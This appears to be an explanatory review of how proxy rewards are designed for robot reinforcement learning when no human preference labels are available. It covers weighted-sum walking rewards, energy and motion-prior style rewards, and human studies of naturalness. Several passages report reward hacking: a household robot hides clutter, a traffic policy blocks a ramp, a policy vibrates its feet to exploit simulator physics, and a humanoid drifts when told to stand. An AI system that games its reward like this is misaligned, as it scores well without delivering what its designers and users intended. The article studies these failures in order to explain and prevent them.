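# Proxy rewards for robot learning when human preference feedback is unavailable

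## Reward functions and the human judgements they stand in for

Reinforcement learning trains a robot by trial and error. The robot acts, a formula scores the result, and a learning algorithm changes the robot's behaviour to raise the scores. The score is easy to compute for some tasks, but for others, such as handing over a cup gently, the obvious judge is a person who watches two attempts and picks the better one. People are slow and expensive judges, and often nobody is available to ask, so engineers substitute a score that a computer can calculate by itself, called a proxy reward.

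### How a robot learns from a reward

Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, a set of graduate lecture notes, explains the basic vocabulary with a mobile robot that has to pull into a docking station. The state is whatever the robot needs to know to predict what happens next, here its distance from the dock and its velocity. The action is the command it sends to its motors, here an acceleration. The policy is the rule that maps states to actions, and in current practice it is a neural network. After each action the reward function returns a number:

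r = −(w₁p² + w₂v² + w₃a²)

Here p is the remaining distance to the dock, v is the velocity and a is the acceleration the robot commanded. Each squared quantity is a reward term, and the positive numbers w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the reward weights. The highest possible reward is zero, which the robot receives when it stands still at the dock.

Someone has to choose the weights, because physics does not determine them. With a large w₃, the best policy approaches the dock slowly, while with a small one it approaches fast and brakes hard. Choosing w₃ therefore means deciding how gently the robot should drive, which is already a judgement about what people like.

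Training maximises the return, which is the sum of rewards over time with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count when training the policy. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, found that 0.97 worked well for walking at a commanded speed, and 0.99 for copying long human motions such as a dance. A reward a hundred steps away keeps about 5% of its value at 0.97 and about 37% at 0.99.

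The learning algorithm runs the current policy, records what happened, and makes actions more probable if high returns followed them. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common choice in robotics, collects a batch of experience and improves the policy over a few passes through it, while removing the incentive for very large changes. It then discards the batch and collects another. The algorithm does not check whether the reward matches what the designer meant. Lee warns that a wrong sign, a badly scaled term or a forgotten failure condition can produce high returns without task success.

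The loop also needs a lot of experience. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) reports that a stable two-legged gait usually takes tens of millions of interactions. On a physical robot, that would mean months of continuous running, with worn joints, bad falls and a person standing by to pick the machine up. Nearly everyone therefore trains in a physics simulator and then moves the finished policy to hardware, a step called sim-to-real transfer. Engineers vary the simulated masses, friction and delays during training (domain randomisation) so that the policy can handle differences between the simulator and the real world. Seo and colleagues trained full humanoid walking policies in 15 minutes by running thousands of simulated robots in parallel on a single graphics card, which generated too much experience for a person to watch even a small fraction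 of it.

### Learning the reward from comparisons

It is easy to write down a reward for docking but hard to write one for scrambling an egg, even though most people can tell a good attempt from a bad one. Rewards can instead be learned from people's judgements, and earlier researchers had done this with human rankings in small problems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the idea up to deep neural networks and to simulated bodies with dozens of degrees of freedom.

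Their method, now known as preference-based reinforcement learning, runs three processes at once. The policy acts and produces recordings. A person watches two clips from those recordings, each one to two seconds long, and marks one as better, marks them as equal, or declines to compare them. A neural network fits a reward function to all the labels so far, and the policy trains on the network's output as if it were an ordinary reward.

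The link between labels and rewards is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for turning pairwise choices into scores. Let R(A) be the sum of predicted rewards over clip A, and R(B) the same for clip B. Then

P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

Suppose the network's predicted rewards add up to 2 for clip A and 1 for clip B. The formula then gives a probability of 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73, that a person will choose A. The penalty on the network is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual choice, which is 0.31 if the person chooses A and 1.31 if the person chooses B. If the person chooses B, the next update pulls the two sums closer together or reverses their order. Repeating this process over hundreds of labels produces a reward function that roughly reproduces the person's choices.

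The predicted probability depends only on the difference between the sums. Adding 100 to both would leave it at 0.73, so the labels cannot determine a zero point, and Christiano and colleagues rescaled the fitted rewards before training on them. The formula also gives a stumble the same weight at the start of a clip as at the end. It overestimates how reliable people are, because it predicts near-certain agreement when the sums differ by 10, but people sometimes press the wrong button. The team therefore assumed that one answer in ten is random, which caps the predicted agreement at 95%.

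On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to train policies that came close to those trained on each task's own reward. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as error-free computer-generated labels to equally efficient, except on a four-legged robot called Ant, where they did better. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, a one-legged simulated robot also learned to do repeated backflips and land upright, a task with no built-in reward to compare against. The evidence is limited for such influential work, because each human-label curve comes from a single run and the researchers supplied the labels for two of the eight tasks and for the backflip. Even so, it established that people can teach a robot a behaviour that they can only recognise.

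### Why the labels are often missing

The contractors in that study took three to five seconds per comparison, so 700 comparisons took 35 to 58 minutes. That is little time for one behaviour, but it is two to four times as long as the whole training run for a humanoid in the work of Seo and colleagues. Robot developers also repeatedly train a policy, try it on hardware, fix what the simulator got wrong and train again. If each round needs fresh labels, the labelling limits how fast the project can move. *SPEAR* (2026), a method for robot manipulation, treats this bottleneck as the main reason to look for automated judges.

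Christiano and colleagues tested whether labels could be collected once and reused by training with only comparisons gathered at the beginning, and the results were poor. Early clips show a clumsy policy, so the fitted reward covers only clumsy behaviour. As the policy improves, it reaches situations that nobody has judged, and it keeps maximising whatever reward the network outputs there. In the video game Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but did not try to win any, so volleys repeated indefinitely. A person therefore has to keep supplying labels as the policy changes. *SPLC* (2026), which studies robots that move through crowds, adds that people struggle to give enough accurate labels even for a fixed set of recordings, because real tasks are complicated and annotators are subjective. It generates the labels automatically from written criteria instead.

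Designers must also decide whose preferences to collect. The maker of a powered exoskeleton would like to know how each wearer prefers to walk, but it designs the controller before meeting most of them. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) expect each user to provide only a few noisy labels, too few to fit a stable reward. Medical exoskeletons in the United States also need software validation and clinical evaluation, and a separate learned policy for every wearer would multiply that work. Paid annotators are easier to find, but their preferences then determine how the device behaves for everyone else.

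Some comparisons are also unsafe to collect. A policy early in training acts more or less at random, and Kim and colleagues note that asking for live feedback at that stage may expose users or hardware to dangerous movements. Simulation avoids this danger but loses some of the information, because a person watching a clip of a simulated feeding robot cannot feel how hard the spoon pressed.

The last reason concerns research more than products. To compare two learning algorithms fairly, researchers want to run each one many times against the same judge. In *B-Pref*, a benchmark for preference-based reinforcement learning, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) call human input prohibitive for this purpose. Researchers also cannot observe a human judge's reward function directly, so they cannot use it to check how well the robot did. The benchmark instead uses simulated teachers, which are programs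 that label clips using a known reward and make deliberate errors.

### Task and taste

A proxy reward is a computable score used in place of the human judgement it is meant to track. That judgement may be about whether the robot did the task or how it went about it, and the two are worth distinguishing.

A simulator can check whether a cube is on the shelf, and a person would nearly always give the same answer, so a formula for task success mostly replaces a simple check by a person. Other judgements are matters of taste. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper, asks people to tag why they preferred one behaviour over another, with reasons such as predictability, legibility (how easily an onlooker can tell what the robot is about to do), safety and smoothness. No sensor measures these qualities directly, and reasonable people can disagree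 about them. *Assistive Gym* (2019) and *Assistax* (2025), both simulators of robots that physically assist people, compute separate task and preference rewards and then combine them. In work on walking and animation-like motion, the taste component is often called the style reward.

The distinction matters most when a designer evaluates a proxy. They can check a task proxy against outcomes, such as whether the cube reached the shelf, but checking a taste proxy requires asking people, which they cannot do.

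The Ant robot did better with human labels, apparently because Christiano and colleagues had told the labellers to prefer clips in which it stood upright. That instruction seems to be about posture, but it also helped the robot learn to move.

### When the proxy and the purpose come apart

Reward hacking means scoring well on a proxy reward without doing what its designer wanted. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) gives the example of a household robot whose owner wants a clean house with everything where it belongs. The robot's reward penalises visible clutter, so the robot hides things under tables and in the wrong cabinets.

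*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a definition that explains why a sensible person would write such a reward. A score is a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions visited by a base policy, meaning some ordinary way of behaving. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In homes where people tidy up in the normal way, less visible clutter does go with a tidier house, so the designer was right about the behaviour they had in mind. But the correlation need not hold in states that the base policy never reaches, as *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) emphasises, and in those states a strong optimiser can do well on the proxy alone. The definition is awkward for a robot that starts from random movement, because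 almost any policy would earn more true reward than that and so would not count as reward hacking. The looser sense of the term is more useful for such robots.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. They found that this almost never holds over the set of all policies that may choose actions at random. Unless the proxy is a rescaled copy of the true reward, one of the two reward functions has to be constant, and so useless for training. This is because a policy's return is a sum of rewards weighted by how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. Both returns are therefore linear in the visit counts, and two linear functions that point in different directions always leave some direction in which one rises while the other falls.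 The result shows that this direction exists, but not that training will find it.

In practice it helps to know what sort of mistake to look for. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, sort faulty proxies into three kinds, which translate to robots as follows:

- Wrong weights (misweighting): the reward has the right terms in the wrong proportions, as when a small penalty on impact lets an arm slam a cup onto the table to save half a second.
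- Wrong concept (ontological misspecification): the reward measures something else in place of the thing wanted, as when closeness between gripper and block stands in for holding the block.
- Wrong scope: the reward measures the right thing in too few places or for too short a time, as when a collision penalty covers only the gripper and the elbow sweeps the shelf clear.

"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" (Pan et al., 2022) tests what happens as the learner gets stronger. It reports training policies on nine faulty proxies across four simulated problems (road traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game), with network sizes varying by a factor of a hundred or more. Five of the nine proxies led to a loss of true reward, and in four of those the loss came suddenly, at some threshold of network size. In one traffic problem, the true aim was short commutes and the proxy was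 high average speed. Policies with small networks let a car merge from the ramp onto the highway, but those with larger networks stopped it on the ramp permanently so that the more numerous cars on the main road never had to slow down.

Only one of the four misweighted proxies did damage, compared with three of the four that used a wrong concept and the one that had a wrong scope. These proportions are weak evidence about robotics, because there were only nine examples, all made by hand, and none involved a robot with legs or arms. The more transferable finding is that hacking occurred even though the proxy and true rewards were strongly correlated in most cases. A reward that tracks human judgement well for one policy may stop doing so when the policy improves.

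Designers who lack human labels most often write the reward by hand, for example for walking, grasping and stacking, or keeping a patient comfortable while the robot feeds them. Some draw the reward weights at random during training and let the robot's operator choose the final weights. Others use a simulated teacher to produce the preference labels, have a language model write the reward code, or use language and vision models to evaluate the robot's behaviour.

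## The weighted-sum reward used for walking robots

Hand-written rewards for walking robots usually add up about ten terms, each with its own weight. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues published a nine-term version with their training code, now known as Legged-Gym. With this reward, the four-legged robot ANYmal learned to walk up and down stairs in under 20 minutes of training on 4,096 simulated copies. Other groups have since reused the code and much of the reward.

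The list below closely resembles the original. It comes from *MAPL* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which used it as the expert-written baseline for a reward learned from a language model's judgements.

| Term | What it computes at each time step | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Walking-speed tracking | exp(−error²/0.25), forward and sideways speed | +1.0 |
| Turning-speed tracking | exp(−error²/0.25), turning speed | +0.5 |
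| Vertical speed | squared up-and-down speed of the trunk | −2.0 |
| Roll and pitch speed | squared speed at which the trunk tips | −0.05 |
| Joint torque | squared torques, summed over the joints | −0.00001 |
| Joint acceleration | squared accelerations, summed over the joints | −0.00000025 |
| Collision | 1 if a thigh or calf hits something | −1.0 |
| Joint limit | 1 if a joint goes past its allowed range | −10 |
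| Foot air time | time the feet spend off the ground | +1.0 |
| Action smoothing | squared change from the previous action | −0.01 |

### What each term is for

The two tracking terms define the task. An operator commands a velocity, and at each time step the robot earns up to one point for matching the walking speed and up to half a point for matching the turning speed. Small errors lose little of the reward and large errors lose most of it. For walking speed, the robot gets 96% of the point with an error of 0.1 m/s, 37% with 0.5 m/s and 2% with 1 m/s. The robot loses as much for walking 0.2 m/s too slowly as for walking 0.2 m/s too fast. This reflects a small judgement by the designer about people, since someone walking just in front of the robot might consider going too fast worse.

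The penalties on vertical speed and on roll and pitch speed keep the trunk level. They are partly practical, since a level trunk gives cameras a steadier view and a trunk that drops quickly lands hard. They also rest on the idea that a steady robot looks better than a bouncy one, although a galloping dog's trunk rises and falls a good deal and few people would call that a defect. In the experiments of Rudin and colleagues, ANYmal always ended up trotting, although the reward specified no gait. *Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) attributes this tendency to settle on one gait, usually a trot, to heavy reward engineering.

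The torque, joint acceleration and action smoothing terms mostly protect the hardware. An action here is a target angle for each joint, which a simple controller on the robot converts into torque. If the policy switches these targets back and forth rapidly, a simulated motor can follow them, but a real one overheats or lags behind. Penalising this behaviour therefore reduces wear and helps with sim-to-real transfer. Yet Rudin and colleagues say they added these penalties to get a "smoother, more natural motion". One term can serve both purposes, and its weight doesn't show how much of the penalty is for the hardware and how much is for the look of the motion.

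The terms cannot be ranked by comparing the weights in the table, because they are measured in different units. The weights on torque and acceleration are tiny, but they multiply large numbers. If each of a robot's 12 joints exerts 10 newton-metres, the squared torques add up to 1,200 and the penalty is 0.012 per step. If each joint accelerates at 200 radians per second squared, the acceleration penalty is 0.12, about as much as the robot would lose for a speed error of 0.18 m/s.

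The penalties for collisions and for exceeding joint limits serve almost entirely to protect the hardware, and the joint-limit penalty of 10 is closer to a prohibition than a preference. Designers differ widely on collisions. Chen and colleagues subtract a full point for each one, which cancels the reward for a time step of perfect walking. In the original table, the penalty is a thousandth of a point relative to the same tracking reward. The original weight on vertical speed is also different, at 4 instead of 2.

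The foot air time term is the one most openly based on taste. The original formula subtracts half a second from the time each foot spends in the air, so a 0.7-second swing adds to the reward and a 0.3-second swing reduces it. The stated reason for encouraging longer steps is that they result in "a more visually appealing behavior", though they may also help a robot clear obstacles.

The researchers were the only judges of whether a gait was appealing. Rudin and colleagues report that early policies often dragged a leg or carried the body unreasonably high or low, and that they adjusted the weights until they had a policy fit for the physical robot. They also had to change the reward for other robots. They lowered the torque penalty for the Unitree A1, a quadruped a quarter of ANYmal's weight. Cassie, a two-legged robot, would not walk until they added a reward for standing on one foot.

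### How one weight changes which gait wins

Consider two gaits and, for simplicity, only two terms: speed tracking and the penalty on vertical speed. Gait A follows the command closely but bounces, with a speed error of 0.1 m/s and a vertical speed of 0.3 m/s. Gait B is less accurate but smoother, with an error of 0.2 m/s and a vertical speed of 0.1 m/s. Treating those values as constant, each time step scores:

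Gait A: exp(−0.1²/0.25) − 2 × 0.3² = 0.96 − 0.18 = 0.78

Gait B: exp(−0.2²/0.25) − 2 × 0.1² = 0.85 − 0.02 = 0.83

Gait B wins. Now halve the penalty, from 2 to 1:

Gait A: 0.96 − 0.09 = 0.87

Gait B: 0.85 − 0.01 = 0.84

Gait A scores higher, although neither gait has changed. With the original weight of 4, gait B scores higher, by 0.81 to 0.60. The order flips at a weight of about 1.36.

If a person watched both gaits and preferred A, the reward would match their preference only if the weight were below 1.36, or above 1.36 if they preferred B. A single preference label therefore rules out part of the range for one weight. Determining ten weights would take many labels, and people might well prefer different gaits for a robot carrying soup and a robot chasing a ball. Some designers put off the choice by training one policy that accepts the weights as an input. Most pick a set of weights, look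 at the result and adjust.

The designer sets how much of one reward term offsets another, and this trade-off stays the same at every training update. Training does not compare two finished gaits, though, and a lower penalty on bouncing moves the policy only gradually towards more bounce.

### Energy in place of style terms

One way to avoid most of these choices is to penalise energy use and let the gait follow from physics. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, took the idea from biology. Movement uses a large part of an animal's energy, so evolution should favour gaits that use little of it. Earlier research had used this reasoning to explain why horses change gait at different speeds. If the same holds for robots, natural-looking motion should appear without anyone describing it.

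Their reward has three parts:

r = −(20·|speed error| + sideways speed² + turning speed²) − 0.04·(τ · q̇) + 20·(target speed)

The product τ · q̇ is the robot's mechanical power, the sum over its 12 motors of torque times joint speed. The last term is a bonus for every time step in which the robot has not fallen. The bonus is well sized because it exactly cancels the speed-error penalty for standing still. A robot that stands still also uses no mechanical power, so it scores zero. A robot that walks at the target speed scores the whole bonus minus the energy penalty. During training, the A1 first learned to stand still and then began to walk.

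The team trained three separate policies, one per target speed, and a different gait emerged at each:

- At 0.375 m/s the robot walked, putting its feet down one at a time.
- At 0.9 m/s it trotted, with diagonally opposite legs moving together.
- At 1.5 m/s it bounced, landing on all four feet at nearly the same moment and spending about half of each cycle in the air.

The same footfall patterns appeared on the physical robot without further training. In simulation, the learned policies used 30.7 units of energy per metre for walking, 41.2 for trotting and 90.7 for bouncing. A conventional controller, which plans leg forces for a footfall pattern an engineer fixed in advance, used 87.0, 77.2 and 93.9. The learned policies therefore saved 65%, 47% and only 3%. This comparison somewhat favours them, because the conventional controller is not optimised for energy use.

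When Fu and colleagues removed the energy penalty, the robot moved by tapping its feet at high frequency, which could burn out real motors. With the penalty in place, several quantities that other designers penalise separately, including torque, foot slip and abrupt changes of action, fell during training without penalties of their own. Many of the reward terms in Legged-Gym may therefore indirectly penalise wasted energy.

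Energy alone was not enough to produce these gaits, however. The three gaits emerged on slightly bumpy simulated ground, but on perfectly flat ground, all ten training runs with the same reward produced tilted and unstable gaits. The bumps led to behavior that other designers use reward terms to encourage, such as the robot lifting its feet. For rough terrain, the team also suggests penalizing hard impacts, which can damage the robot quickly.

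A single policy for all speeds was harder. When the researchers trained one directly, it learned to walk and trot but never to bounce, and they had to start it off by imitating the three separate policies. Liang and colleagues trace the difficulty to the reward: energy use per second grows with speed, so a weight that suits slow walking is wrong for running. They divide power by the amount of movement instead:

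r_energy = exp(−Σ|τ||q̇| / (1000·|forward speed| + 500·|turning speed|))

They also take absolute values, because a motor that brakes a joint does not recharge the battery. In Fu and colleagues' formula, braking at one joint offsets work done at another.

With this term, a single policy for the Unitree Go1 changed gait with speed by itself. The robot put its feet down one by one below about 0.4 m/s, moved them in diagonal pairs above that, trotted from about 1.1 m/s, and briefly had all feet off the ground while trotting above 1.7 m/s. With an energy weight of zero, it bounced at every speed. With a weight of 1.5, it stood still whenever the command exceeded 1.9 m/s, which saved energy but failed the task. A weight of 1.0 worked at every speed, but Liang and colleagues still needed extra terms for collisions, jerky actions and trunk tilt.

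At 1.5 m/s, one robot trained to save energy bounced and another trotted. Minimising energy evidently does not produce the same gait in robots with different bodies and energy formulas. *DeepTransition* (2023) questions whether energy is the main driver of gait. It tested 27 combinations of weights for avoiding falls, saving energy and limiting peak forces on a quadruped crossing gaps. The robot succeeded most often with the largest weight on avoiding falls and the smallest weights on the other two.

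Using energy as a proxy for human preference assumes that efficient gaits resemble those of animals and that people like gaits that resemble an animal's. Fu and colleagues have some evidence for the first assumption but did not test the second. They computed the Froude number, which biologists use to compare animals of different sizes and which is speed squared divided by the product of gravity and hip height. It was 0.059, 0.316 and 1.110 for the robot's three gaits, compared with 0.05, 0.30 and 1.10 for sheep at the speeds where they change gait.

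### Style learned from a dog

In *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022) took 4.5 seconds of motion capture from a German Shepherd pacing, trotting, cantering and turning on the spot, and converted it to the joint angles of the A1. They then used adversarial motion priors (AMP), a technique from computer animation, to turn the recording into a style reward.

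The technique trains a second neural network, the discriminator, alongside the policy. The discriminator receives two successive states of a body and outputs a number D. Its training pushes D towards +1 for pairs from the dog recording and towards −1 for pairs from the robot. The style reward is

r_style = max[0, 1 − 0.25(D − 1)²]

The style reward is 1 for a movement that the discriminator scores as fully dog-like (D = 1), 0.75 for one that it cannot classify either way (D = 0), and 0 for one that it scores as clearly robotic (D = −1). The total reward is 0.35 times the task reward for following speed commands plus 0.65 times the style reward. As the robot gets better at resembling the dog, the discriminator trains on the new movements and learns to detect subtler differences, which the policy then learns to remove.

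The discriminator scores only short transitions, so the robot does not have to reproduce the recording in order. It can turn or walk at speeds that the dog never showed, as long as each transition resembles those in the data.

The experiment compared three rewards in simulation: the task reward alone, the task reward plus 13 hand-written style terms like those in Legged Gym, and the task reward plus the learned style reward. It measured efficiency by cost of transport, which is mechanical power divided by weight times speed, so lower is better.

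| Commanded speed | 0.4 m/s | 0.8 m/s | 1.2 m/s | 1.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of transport, task reward only | 14.03 | 8.00 | 6.05 | 5.18 |
| Cost of transport, hand-written style | 1.54 | 1.37 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| Cost of transport, learned style | 1.07 | 0.93 | 1.02 | 1.12 |
| Actual speed, task reward only | 0.42 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 1.61 |
| Actual speed, hand-written style | 0.41 | 0.88 | 1.28 | 1.67 |
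| Actual speed, learned style | 0.36 | 0.77 | 1.11 | 1.52 |

The task-only policy was the most accurate at three of the four speeds, but it moved by vibrating its feet violently against the ground, exploiting errors in the simulator's physics. The researchers considered it too dangerous to try on a real robot. This is the clearest evidence that style terms serve a practical purpose, since rewarding the task alone produced a policy that only worked in simulation.

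The learned style reward cut the cost of transport by 21% to 32% relative to the hand-written terms, although the robot walked 4% to 10% more slowly than commanded. Escontrela and colleagues suggest that the policy learned efficient ways of moving that dogs had evolved. This is plausible, but the hand-written reward had no energy term, only terms for related quantities such as torque. Comparing the style reward with Fu and colleagues' energy reward would have tested the explanation better.

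The two projects used the same model of robot but produced different gaits. The A1 trained to save energy trotted at 0.9 m/s. The A1 trained on the dog recording paced at 0.8 m/s, moving both legs on one side together, and changed to a trot or a canter at higher speeds. The recording included pacing but no ordinary walk, so the choice of clips partly determined the robot's gait.

The designer no longer needs to define good motion in 13 formulas, but does need to decide whose motion to copy and how much resemblance should count relative to the task. By choosing a German Shepherd and a weight of 0.65, the researchers in effect assumed that people want a robot that moves like a dog. They described the results as natural based on their own observation and the gait patterns, without asking anyone else.

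### Motion priors since 2025

Motion priors are still widely used, now also to make humanoid robots imitate human movement. Like the dog experiment, *DAMP* (2026) adds a discriminator's style reward to a task reward, in this case to make a humanoid's walk "natural and human-like". Other recent work changes where the reference motion comes from, what the style reward measures, or how designers build it.

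Some reference motions do not come from animals. *PALO* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same style formula for a quadruped that can adjust its height and tilt on command. The robot first trains on flat ground with hand-written reward terms, and a recording of its movement becomes the discriminator's expert data. It then learns to cross rough terrain in the recorded style. This avoids having to fit a dog's skeleton to a robot, but the style again reflects the taste of whoever wrote the reward terms. *ADP* (2026) describes earlier work that took its reference motions from an optimiser working on a simplified model of the robot.

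Several groups have also found that a robot can look right without moving well. *Guiding Energy-Efficient Locomotion through Impact Mitigation Rewards* (2025) argues that a discriminator mainly captures visible patterns of movement and misses how an animal's body absorbs impacts, so it adds a separate hand-written term for impact absorption. *ADP* argues that recovering from a shove depends on momentum and on where the feet push, so its discriminator compares those dynamics instead of postures.

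In *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion*, Choi, Kim and Kim (2026) explain why copying human motion may not save energy. Human tendons store and return energy at each step, but a humanoid's motors do not, so the same joint angles can require much more energy from the robot. Early in training, they tilted gravity as if the robot were walking down a 5° slope, then gradually removed the tilt. On a physical Unitree G1 that also used a human motion prior, this reduced the energy needed to walk forward by 16.3%. Without the prior, the reduction was 4.5%, which was within the variation between trials.

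The discriminator may be falling out of use, because it has to be retrained with every policy and training the two networks against each other can be unstable. *FMP* (2026) is one of several methods that train a generative model on the motion data and then freeze it, so that the same model can supply style rewards for many tasks. *FMP* adds an explicit reference motion, which it computes from what the robot has just done, and rewards the robot for following it. A designer can inspect this reference or apply it only to the arms or legs, but the style it rewards still depends on which recordings someone chose.

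### What people prefer when researchers ask them

Researchers could check all of these methods by showing people the results, but they rarely do. *Humanoid Factors* (2026) criticizes evaluations of humanoids for still mostly measuring whether the robot finished the task. *Robot Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2026) calls human-centred evaluation of robot motion relatively underexplored. Existing studies are small or only indirectly related to reward design.

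The best support for reference motions comes from *Benchmarking the Full-Order Model Optimization Based Imitation in the Humanoid Robot* (2023), in which 51 people, most of whom had never worked with walking robots, watched videos of three humanoid gaits and rated how natural each looked on a five-point scale. Two gaits whose training used reference trajectories had median ratings of 4.0 and 3.6, and the third had 2.3. This fits the idea that adding a reference works better than using the reward alone. However, the study used only one video per gait, and its references came from optimising a model of the robot, so it is weak evidence about copying human or animal motion.

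A study of robot dogs suggests the opposite. *Quadrupedal Spine Control Strategies* (Hafner, Liu and colleagues, 2025) simulated a robot the size of a toy poodle with a flexible spine. It compared a rigid spine with four ways of moving the spine, one of which copied measurements from real dogs. Each of 49 online participants watched 18 videos showing three versions side by side, and picked the most natural, the least natural and the one they would most like to interact with. The researchers expected the motion copied from real dogs to do best, but it came last, behind even the rigid spine.

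Several features of the study limit what this result can show. The measurements came from beagles, which are larger than the robot, and viewers had nothing in the video to judge the robot's size by. The researchers also chose the settings for the competing strategies partly by how natural they looked, but set the real-dog version by hand without the same search. Only the spine copied a dog, since a conventional controller moved the legs. Even so, the result shows that faithfully copying one part of an animal does not guarantee that people will find a robot natural. Several participants said that too much movement looked robotic, while others found the larger movements lively.

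Hafner and colleagues also provide a rare test of energy use as a proxy for human preference. The rigid spine was the most efficient but ranked third for naturalness. Among the four moving spines, the efficiency and naturalness rankings matched exactly when the robot turned and closely when it trotted, but not at all when it walked. With only four spines to compare, this is weak evidence. The link between naturalness and liking is better supported, since people wanted to interact with the version they had called most natural in 862 of 882 choices. If designers could measure naturalness, it would be a reasonable proxy for liking, at least when people watch the robot on video.

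There is better evidence of how far today's humanoids are from moving naturally. In *Towards Motion Turing Test*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 five-second clips of people and of 11 humanoid models, many filmed at robotics fairs and competitions. They converted every clip into the same featureless body to hide metal and skin. Thirty people, five of whom were later excluded for inconsistency, rated each clip from 0 (completely robotic) to 5 (indistinguishable from a human). For walking, real people averaged 3.92 and physical robots 2.61. The gap was wider for running (3.73 against 1.47) and widest for jumping (4.43 against 1.20). Walking may have the smallest gap partly because reward designers have given it the most attention, but the clips came from 28 teams with different methods and so cannot show which rewards work best. Robots in simulation also scored higher than physical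 ones, so a designer who judges style in the simulator will tend to overestimate how natural the physical robot looks.

There is less evidence on whether people are comfortable around a walking robot than on whether it resembles a real dog. In *Can Quadruped Navigation Robots be Used as Guide Dogs?* (2022), blind and low-vision people followed a quadruped and a wheeled robot. They rated the wheeled robot significantly higher, and most trusted it more. One participant was afraid throughout that the quadruped would step on their foot. The Legged-Gym reward has no term for where the feet land relative to a person, and a robot that imitated a real dog perfectly could still cause the same worry.

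People's preferences also depend on what a robot is for. In *ELEGNT* (2025), participants rated a non-humanoid robot at 56 out of 100 when its movements were expressive and at 29 when they were purely functional, and the gap was larger in social tasks. In *Toward an Expressive Bipedal Robot* (2018), 100 online participants judged how well animated walks matched style labels. Penalizing every unnecessary movement would remove much of the expression such robots are designed for.

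None of these studies directly tested the weights in the Legged-Gym table by varying them and asking people to compare the resulting gaits. Li and colleagues came closest. They trained a small network to predict their participants' ratings from body motion, and they propose using it as a reward when training humanoids. Such a reward would at least start from 500 hours of human judgements, but the participants judged how human a motion looked, not whether they would want to stand next to a robot moving that way.

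## How a walking reward failed on one simulated humanoid

Researchers usually publish the walking reward that worked and say little about the versions that did not. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Bora (2026) recorded what went wrong while training a simulated humanoid, 1.91 m tall and weighing 69 kg, with a standard weighted-sum reward. The policy set target angles for 11 joints in the legs and waist, while simple controllers held the arms and neck. Bora trained it in four stages, each continuing from the last: standing and walking, walking faster, coping with fast arm movements, and following leg motions. Training took about 13,500 rounds of PPO, or 14 hours on a laptop.

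Bora worked alone and ran every experiment in simulation, using one random seed and a robot model whose masses and motor limits are rough estimates. The comparisons are mostly between single, unrepeated runs. The measurements therefore cannot show how common these failures are, or how well the repairs would work on another robot. The mathematical arguments are more reliable because they do not depend on this robot.

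### Drifting on a command to stand

The reward for following speed commands had the same form as in Legged-Gym. When the command is to stand still and the robot drifts at speed v, it earns

exp(−v²/0.25)

This bell-shaped curve is a Gaussian kernel. Its slope, −8v·exp(−4v²), is zero at the peak, where v = 0. A drift of 0.05 m/s reduces the reward by only 1%, and at 0.2 m/s the robot still receives 0.85 points out of 1.

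Now suppose drifting also has a small benefit, such as Bora's example that stepping slightly forward may be easier to balance than standing still. If the benefit is worth 0.4 points per m/s, a drift of 0.05 m/s gains 0.020 points and loses 0.010 in tracking, so the robot scores higher by drifting. A smaller benefit would reduce the best drift speed, but not to zero, because the benefit shrinks in proportion to v and the tracking loss in proportion to v², so the benefit is always larger at a low enough speed.

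The proof shows that standing perfectly still is not optimal, but the optimal drift could be tiny. With a benefit of b points per m/s, it is roughly b/8 m/s when b is small. For the optimal drift to reach 0.2 m/s, the benefit would have to be about 1.4 points per m/s, which is large compared with a tracking reward of at most 1.

Bora's policy crept forward on every command to stand. The fix was an extra penalty of 1.5|v|, applied only when the commanded speed is zero. An absolute value has a corner at zero instead of a flat top, so the penalty also grows in proportion to v. In the example above, a drift of 0.05 m/s now loses a further 0.075 points and no longer raises the total reward. Standing still scores higher than a slight drift as long as drifting gains less than 1.5 points per m/s.

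With this cost, the robot drifted at 0.01 to 0.04 m/s. At 0.04 m/s, it would still move 2.4 m in a minute. Bora gives no figure for the drift before the repair, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

*Revisiting Reward Design and Evaluation for Robust Humanoid Standing and Walking* (van Marum, Shrestha and colleagues, 2024) supports the repair. Its reward for the physical humanoid Digit uses the squared speed error when the robot walks and the unsquared error when it stands. At an error of 0.2 m/s, the walking formula gives 82% of the full reward and the standing formula gives 37%. The researchers did not test this choice separately.

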